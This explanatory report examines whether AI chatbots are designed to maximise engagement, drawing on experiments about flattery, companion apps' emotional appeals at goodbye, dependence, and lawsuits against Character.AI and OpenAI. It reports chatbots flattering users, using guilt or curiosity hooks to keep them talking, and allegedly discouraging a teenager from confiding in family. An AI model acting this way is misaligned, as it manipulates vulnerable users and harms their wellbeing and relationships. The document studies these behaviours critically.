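| Replika | Attachment among users, and a charge for erotic messages | Inferred |
| xAI's companion characters | A relationship score that rises as the user talks to the character | Inferred |
| Character.AI | Characters designed for open-ended conversation, and allegations in lawsuits | Inferred |

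In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines that contractors were using to train Meta's chatbots. A chatbot could send a follow-up only if the user had written to it at least five times in the previous two weeks, and it had to stop if the user ignored the first one. One stated aim of the project was to improve retention. The limits suggest that Meta wanted users to return but was trying not to pester them.

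Replika shows that a company can profit from users' attachment without selling ads. The app lets people create chatbot friends, and around 2020 it ran on OpenAI's technology. Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to keep supplying the app, and the companies eventually stopped working together.

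Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said some of the harm to users from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Her tests are good evidence of what OpenAI knew about its model, but they are not evidence about Replika's metrics.

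The inference that engagement metrics shaped xAI's characters and Character.AI is reasonable but incomplete. A score that rises with conversation is meant to encourage conversation, as Snapchat's streaks encourage daily messages. But the score alone isn't evidence of whether xAI measured the effect or what it would have done about a bad result.

### "We do not optimize for time spent"

OpenAI most clearly denies optimizing for engagement in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which sets out five principles for its ads. Under the fifth, the company wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and said that it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. When it began testing ads three weeks later, it went through the same principles, but under the fifth it discussed how relevant ads could be and did not mention time spent. The omission is odd,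 though it does not retract the earlier statement.

A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) called this pledge harder to keep than the promises about labelling ads and protecting data. Hitzig expects the first ads to follow the company's principles and later ones to stray from them, as Facebook strayed from its early privacy commitments. She also suspects that OpenAI already pursues daily users by making the model more flattering. Her time at the company gives that opinion some weight, but in the essay she cites press reports for the pursuit of daily users and says only that the use of flattery to attract them is likely.

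The denial can be literally true while the company pursues engagement in another form. Suppose one person opens ChatGPT for two minutes every day in a 30-day month, and another uses it once, for four hours. The second person spends four times as long in the app, but the first adds 30 times as much to the count of daily users. A company with a daily-user target wants more people like the first and has no reason to care about time spent. It might well build a better product than a company that pursued long sessions. But OpenAI had to withdraw HH, the candidate that brought more people back each day.

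OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Zuckerberg made much the same argument to the jury in Los Angeles, and it has the same weakness here.

Elsewhere, OpenAI has proposed a different standard, which is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This standard is humane, but outsiders can't check whether ChatGPT meets it.

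They currently can't check the statement about time spent either. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* describes OpenAI's assurances about ads and privacy as stated principles, not audited facts. Outside tests of the chatbot would show how much it flatters people, but not why it does so.

Verification would require internal records of what the company rewards in training, how it chooses which model to release, and what earns teams their bonuses. The training records would need to show why the company chose each signal, since Meta's hearts brought retention in indirectly. The most persuasive release record would show that the company rejected a candidate as too flattering even though it raised daily use. Bonuses matter because a company that pays teams for daily users, as Facebook reportedly paid for engagement, will probably get those users whatever its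 principles are.

Somebody independent would have to see those records. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* proposes regular audits of AI advertising systems and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who align the model. The audits would also have to cover how the model is trained to reply, because OpenAI already keeps its ad system separate, and an audit of that system alone would miss flattery in the replies. Hitzig proposes a board that includes user representatives and has binding authority over how companies use conversations for advertising. OpenAI has neither the audits nor the board, so for now the public depends on leaks, the company's own post-mortems and whatever lawsuits force it to hand over.

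## Does flattery bring users back, and do heavy users become dependent?

HH, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew, flattered its users and brought more of them back each day. But it also differed from earlier versions in other ways, so the flattery may not be why they came back. Experiments that vary one thing at a time make the effect of flattery easier to isolate.

The fear about engagement-driven chatbots combines four claims: people prefer flattery, flattery makes them return, heavy use makes them dependent, and dependence harms them. There is good evidence that people prefer flattery, but the evidence that it brings them back is mostly people saying they would return. Most of the evidence on dependence and harm is correlational, and the few randomized trials have conflicting results.

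### Do people prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which users of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

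Participants rated the flattering replies about 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. In the live chats, flattery left people about 25% more convinced that they were right in the dispute and 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

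The main weakness is that the experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one. The instructions for the live chats, given in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, required one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might have liked a chatbot that asked a few good questions just as much as the flattering one. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

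The flattering model was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. On 2,000 posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, 11 models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average. The researchers tested those models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Do they come back for it?

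Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions. After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering model scored 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Participants stated this intention minutes after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they returned. In one of the imagined disputes, flattery had the same 13% effect, while a warm, chatty style had no reliable effect, so agreement seems to have mattered more than friendliness.

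No public experiment appears to have varied only the flattery and counted return visits. Chai counted return visits, but it selected replies for engagement rather than flattery. OpenAI has not published its return-visit figures for HH.

Better evidence on how people's tastes change over time comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots of varying warmth. Participants talked to their chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished the study.

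The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. At one extreme, which they call "relationship-seeking", the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and expressed a personal interest in the user. At the other, it was cold and formal. Relationship-seeking behavior only partly overlaps with flattery.

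In the first session, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones. At that rate, the gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions. Participants never found the warm chatbots more helpful. A company that ran a short A/B test would have overestimated how much users would keep enjoying the warmer model.

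People also liked moderate warmth best, and the most intense version put them off. On a scale where 1 is the warmest version, appeal peaked at about 0.5, and the researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at 0.28. Most companies could therefore still have made their chatbots somewhat more appealing by making them warmer. Giving the model access to earlier conversations did not change how engaging people found it.

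### Keeping people past goodbye

A company can also try to keep users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion chatbots respond when users say goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones. A goodbye is a clear signal to the company that the user is about to leave.

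The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional appeal. The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used such an appeal.

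These replies show how the apps behaved, but they are weak evidence of what the companies intended. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, although it had published a paper on choosing replies that keep people writing. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI also offer huge numbers of characters, many written by users, so a jealous boyfriend character may act clingy because its author wrote it that way.

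De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Its reply varied at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to quit an app that sent it.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
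|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

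Every appeal kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. The hint kept people by making them curious. The others mostly drew replies that were either short and annoyed, such as "Are you threatening me?", or polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, though a count of messages would have made them look more engaged.

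The begging and the arm-grabbing would probably drive users away in the long run, so a company that tracked retention in its A/B tests might drop them. The hint is more worrying because it kept people longest and made them no more likely to want to quit. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

The gain was still only 82 seconds, among paid participants whom the researchers had told to say goodbye. None of these experiments measured whether anyone came back the next day.

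### What would addiction mean?

The World Health Organization recognizes one addiction to a digital product, gaming disorder. Someone with the disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally must last at least a year. The American Psychiatric Association's manual recognizes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming as a condition that needs more research. Neither organization recognizes addiction to social media or chatbots.

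Psychiatrists who want social media addiction to be a diagnosis point to people who repeatedly try and fail to cut down. Sceptics answer that heavy use is often a symptom of depression or loneliness, and that questionnaires adapted from drug research can make ordinary enthusiasm look like an illness. People also use "addicted" loosely. In a survey that Kirk and colleagues cite, half of Americans call themselves addicted to their phones, though fewer have a disorder that wrecks their lives.

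Dependence on chatbots is also hard to judge from how often people use them, because people use them for so many purposes. Someone who opens a chatbot thirty times a day may be lonely or a programmer using it for work.

Researchers in the trials described here used questionnaires to measure attachment, emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and getting upset without it) or problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). A high score is a reason for concern, but it falls well short of a clinical diagnosis, and none of the trials diagnosed anyone with an addiction.

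### Does heavy use cause dependence?

The study most often cited for this claim is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The trial led some of OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest reminders to take a break. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

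People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. Most people scored low for dependence, however, and the average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The main weakness is that the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but not the amount of use. Participants chose how long to stay beyond the daily five minutes, so the people who stayed longest may have been different to begin with. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't say whether ChatGPT or the time of year was the reason participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end.

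The randomized part of the trial fits poorly with the claim that more use produces more dependence. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than people with text. But for a given amount of use, the voice made people slightly less dependent, by about 0.1 points on the five-point scale. This comparison may be biased, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the voice itself had changed.

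Loneliness may lead to chatbot use instead of resulting from it. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that participants who were lonelier at the start went on to have more emotional conversations. Loneliness at the start also predicted loneliness at the end very closely (a coefficient of 0.88). Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps, but they could not adjust for everything that happened during the month. For example, a breakup in the second week could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT.

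Many people also left the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 participants, and fewer than two in five completed it.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users, with data that only OpenAI had. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and received 4,076 survey replies. Among about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people showed any given sign of emotional involvement rarely or never. Such signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

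Over time, emotional use stayed level or declined for most of these heavy users and increased for a small group. This suggests that heavy use doesn't steadily make everyone attached. The data can't show whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives caused the small group's increase.

Kirk and colleagues provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, because they randomized how the chatbot behaved. Participants with relationship-seeking chatbots were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more interested in having an AI companion in future, by almost 6 points. Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting, and in addiction the wanting can persist after the liking has faded. These participants' sadness at parting grew over the month even as they found the chatbot less engaging.

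The researchers then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down. They found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But about 25% would have landed in that group if both trends had gone up or down at random.

The difference between the randomized groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

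The rise in sadness over the month came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People can be sad that something is ending without being unable to stop. When the study ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, though those with warm chatbots were no more likely to do so on average than those with cold ones. The trial shows that a chatbot's personality can increase attachment, but it is weaker evidence on whether more hours of use would, since everyone had roughly the same number of sessions.

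*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a smaller experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games were found to be more habit-forming than the companion. The sample was small, and people who would never have chosen a companion app may react differently from those who did.

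Signs of dependence appear in ordinary use. Among 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues analysed 3,850 that showed moderate or severe signs of reliance. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, or worried about running out of messages. The researchers sorted these conversations into groups. In about a quarter of the groups, users had no human support left or had rejected it. In most of the others, users had some support, with gaps that the chatbot seemed to fill. The researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they can't tell whether Claude created the reliance or attracted people who already needed help.

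### Does dependence cause harm?

Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on people's mental health. The difference between the warm and cold versions on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, and there was no clear difference in loneliness or social connection. The warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

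The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed their emotions every day ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed British politics. The emotions group did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, and the politics group did better. This comparison is weaker than the rest because the researchers had not randomly divided people between the one-conversation group and the month-long trial. They suggest that the emotional conversations may have taken time from something more useful.

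The 21-day trial with word games also found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

Two newer studies are less reassuring. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that compared people who stopped using AI with a control group. Stopping reduced loneliness, and the reduction was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts. How many hours a day people normally used AI made no detectable difference to the size of the reduction.

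This is the most direct evidence so far that AI use can make people lonelier. But if chatbots harmed people mainly by taking time from friends, the people who used chatbots for the most hours should have gained the most from stopping. One possible explanation is that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day. Another is that participants estimated their own hours inaccurately. Participants also knew they had stopped, which may have affected their answers. Meta's executives raised the same objection to the company's own Facebook experiment.

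The other study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed Character.AI users for about a year. It reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The study lasted much longer than any of the trials, and its participants had chosen a companion app themselves. But because nobody assigned them to use it, friendships that were already fading could explain the same pattern. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left. About a quarter of those who answered (108 people) had stopped using chatbots altogether.

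There is also some evidence that AI companions benefit users. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness because people feel heard. Participants in that research talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

The results look better in shorter studies. Mood improved after one conversation and loneliness fell over a week, but there was no change after a month, and well-being was lower after a year. Chatbots may comfort people at first and isolate them later, but the year-long study is also the only one without random assignment, so the trend could come from the change in method.

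Flattery can also harm people who aren't dependent or heavy users. A single conversation made Cheng and colleagues' participants less willing to apologize. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it almost at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." In a similar number of cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Such cases were very rare.

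### How strong is the evidence on social media?

Researchers have studied social media for longer and in much larger experiments, and they still disagree about how much harm it does. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

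A later pair of experiments, which academics ran with Meta before the 2020 election, involved more than 35,000 people. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues report that six weeks away from Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.041 for Instagram. The comparison groups also stayed off the platforms for the first week, so these figures may slightly understate the full effect.

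These averages are small, but a minority of users could still be seriously harmed. They also come from people who stopped for a few weeks, so they don't measure the effect on a child who starts at 9 and continues for years.

Economists have also tried to measure how much use people would avoid if they had more self-control. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave around 2,000 American smartphone users an app that could limit their future screen time. People who had this option cut their use of the most tempting apps by about 16% without being paid to. Someone who is happy with how much they scroll has no reason to set such a limit. When the researchers paid people to use their phones less for a few weeks, use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that phone use is habit-forming.

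From these results they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on their economic model, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people had little else to do. It is still more useful than a yes-or-no answer to whether social media is addictive, because most use is probably voluntary and a large part probably isn't.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for chatbots. The finding that some people want a chatbot more as they like it less suggests a self-control problem, but it doesn't measure how many minutes a day people wish they hadn't spent. We can't assume the social media figure applies to chatbots, because much chatbot use is for work or school, and a person who asks for help with a spreadsheet usually stops when it's finished.

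### What about teenagers?

Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions. According to a survey cited by Cheng and colleagues, nearly a third of teenagers talk to AI instead of people about serious matters.

The main experiments involved adults. The average participant was about 40 in the trial by MIT and OpenAI, 38 in the flattery experiments, and between 42 and 46 in the experiments on goodbyes. Teenagers may be more vulnerable because they are still learning to handle quarrels and rejection, and a flattering chatbot offers an easy way to avoid both. However, they may also tire of a chatbot faster than adults do.

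Asking teenagers who already use an AI companion to stop for a month would reveal more about cause and effect than another survey of how lonely they are. It would also be easier to justify than assigning lonely 14-year-olds to a companion for a year, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow.

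## What do the chatbot lawsuits allege, and how have they fared?

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit blaming a chatbot for a user's death or mental illness is known to have reached a verdict. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, settled the best-known case. Most known rulings in the suits against OpenAI concern which court should hear a case.

The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M. in the social media litigation, and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in October 2024. By November 2025 they had six cases against Character.AI and seven against OpenAI, according to a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). They argue, as in K.G.M.'s case, that the company designed its product to keep people using it and failed to warn them of the danger.

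The chatbot suits, however, can draw on transcripts of the conversations, whereas what a teenager saw on Instagram two years ago is hard to reconstruct. The complaints quote the transcripts at length, and the quotations are often appalling. But the transcripts don't show why the company trained the chatbot to write that way or whether anyone there had measured the effect. Internal documents provided that information in Meta's case, but the chatbot suits have not yet produced a comparable public record.

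### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the technology.

Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass for real people, and that they drew her son into romantic and sexual conversations. One character asked him to stay faithful to it. He withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. In his last conversation, the character he was most attached to asked him to come home to it. In the complaint, Garcia also criticized the company for having no age checks and no effective way to keep sexual material from children.

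On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss, holding that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations could only have happened because of the alleged defects.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' words, as it protects video games and films. Conway declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words produced by a language model should count. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and allowed most of the other claims to proceed.

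Conway's ruling left open whether chatbots have free speech rights, though news reports often described it as deciding that they have none. She also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her distinction between the app and the expressions within it is hard to apply. A missing age check clearly belongs to the app, but a character that begs a boy to stay faithful could belong to either.

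No appeals court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. A day or so later, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in state court.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, unfair business practices and wrongful death.

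The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant and discouraged him from turning to anyone else. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to make their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you", according to a passage quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The Raines also allege that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. If true, this is among the most important facts in the case, because it would mean that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger to this particular user.

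In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. They allege that OpenAI first instructed its models to refuse conversations about self-harm, then later instructed them to stay in the conversation. The family argues that this change put engagement ahead of safety. That may be true, but there is also a possible innocent explanation, since abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal person can do harm too. Internal records of why OpenAI made the change would be better evidence of its motive than any number of chat transcripts.

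The family also alleges that flattery was one of GPT-4o's defects, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Adam died on 11 April 2025, before the update that became notorious for flattery and only about two weeks after the previous update. Most of his conversations predate both, so the family needs to show that earlier versions of GPT-4o had the same fault.

The other argument is that OpenAI rushed its testing. The Raines and Florida both allege that it squeezed months of safety tests on GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before a Google event in May 2024. Staff told reporters much the same, so this is one of the better-supported allegations. But negligence requires that the missing care would have prevented the harm. The team whose work was rushed evaluates catastrophic risks, and more time for those tests might not have revealed anything about the risk to a lonely teenager.

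### What OpenAI says in reply

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. The company said he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told it that he was taking a higher dose of a medicine whose label warns of suicidal thoughts in young people. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

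As K.G.M.'s case showed, earlier troubles do not by themselves defeat a claim in California. But causation is harder to prove for a suicide than for anxiety. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die whatever ChatGPT wrote, so the fact that someone talked to it beforehand proves little, and plaintiffs must rely mainly on the content of the conversation.

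The referrals could help either side. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that it kept operating, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger a hundred times and took no stronger action. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That statement could hurt its defense, because the company is accused of encouraging such conversations.

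OpenAI also blamed misuse. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibited bypassing its safeguards, and stated that people used ChatGPT at their own risk. This seems to be its weakest argument, because a manufacturer generally remains responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will use a free chatbot without asking their parents. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the free version had no age verification.

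OpenAI objected that the family had quoted their son's chats selectively. That may be true, but the public can't check because OpenAI filed the full transcripts with the court under seal.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The complaint makes ten claims: four under the state's consumer protection law, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It names Altman as a defendant in every claim except fraudulent misrepresentation, alleging that he personally chose which features to launch and overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Florida wants damages, court orders and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer law.

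Much of Florida's complaint concerns violence, bad medical advice and Altman's honesty. Only a few pages cover its theory about engagement. Florida alleges that ChatGPT flatters users, refers to itself as "I", remembers personal details by default and suggests further topics, all to keep them talking. The state says more conversation gives OpenAI more training data and pushes people towards paid plans.

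The main example is Allan Brooks, who came to believe over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. The complaint says that ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. This is good evidence of how badly one conversation went, but it doesn't show how often that happens or that OpenAI intended it.

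Some of the general evidence is poor. Florida cites a newspaper's finding that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no" across 47,000 conversations. We can't tell how much of that was flattery without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. Florida also cites the trial by MIT and OpenAI, which can't show that heavy use causes loneliness. It describes flattery as a feature designed to manipulate users, whereas OpenAI calls the April 2025 update a mistake.

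The complaint relies largely on press reports and other people's lawsuits. Most of the internal records it cites, such as the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, surfaced in Elon Musk's separate case about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. These records are evidence about money and Altman's candour, but they contain no engagement target or test of a safer design.

| Alleged design choice | Who alleges it | Support outside the complaints |
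|---|---|---|
| Human-like personality | Garcia, the Raines, Florida | Anyone can see it in the product; the companies' reasons are not public |
| Flattery | The Raines, Florida | OpenAI's admission about the April 2025 update |
| Memory | The Raines, Florida | OpenAI's own descriptions of the feature |
| Prolonging conversations | Garcia, the Raines, Florida | Reports of a target for daily users, which is a different measure |
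| Discouraging users from leaving or confiding in others | Garcia, the Raines | Transcripts, which the complaints quote in part |
| Shortened safety testing | The Raines, Florida | Employees' statements to reporters |

None of these is a court finding.

Florida's design claim also lacks a specific safer version of the product, which a plaintiff alleging a defect usually has to describe. Florida proposes a chatbot "without the harm-causing features", which is too vague to test. It also says OpenAI could have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, but neither of those is a design. The school districts suing Meta could point to much more specific changes, such as private accounts for teenagers, along with Meta's own estimate of what they would cost.

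The consumer protection claims look stronger because a court can assess them without deciding how a chatbot ought to talk. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and a court can compare that statement with what the company knew.

So far the two sides have mainly argued over where to hold the case. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request to restrict new models goes far beyond anything the states sought from Meta over infinite scroll, and it is hard to see how a claim about flattery would justify it. Florida had also widened an earlier investigation to consider criminal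 charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No ruling on the injunction is known as of early December.

### The other suits

California has gathered its private cases into one proceeding, much as it did for social media. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, understandably, since they had filed first and the order froze every case until a new judge took over.

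The eight suits in the original petition all concern GPT-4o. Five are about people who died, aged between 16 and 48. The other three were brought by adults who say ChatGPT gave them delusions, and in two cases suicidal thoughts as well. All eight blame similar features: memory, human-like mannerisms, flattery, constant availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement", which means prompting the user to continue. Four also allege that ChatGPT broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

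National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the coordination as a sign that claims over AI harm have grown into large-scale product litigation. That is true of the procedure, but Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective. In October, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December), his father told a reporter that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. The families were still waiting to learn whether the law allows their claims.

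Other suits involve harm to third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate's case is among the 12 in San Francisco. His own estate is suing separately in federal court, and OpenAI failed to halt that case (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 a San Francisco judge issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked until a further hearing, after his former girlfriend said the chatbot had fed his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

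At least three suits concern an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which two people died. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. These cases have little to do with engagement, since a chatbot that wasn't designed to retain users could still answer a dangerous question.

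### Why Section 230 is a weaker shield

Section 230 applies to information "provided by another information content provider", and it defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI's model generates the sentences ChatGPT sends to users, so OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for creating them.

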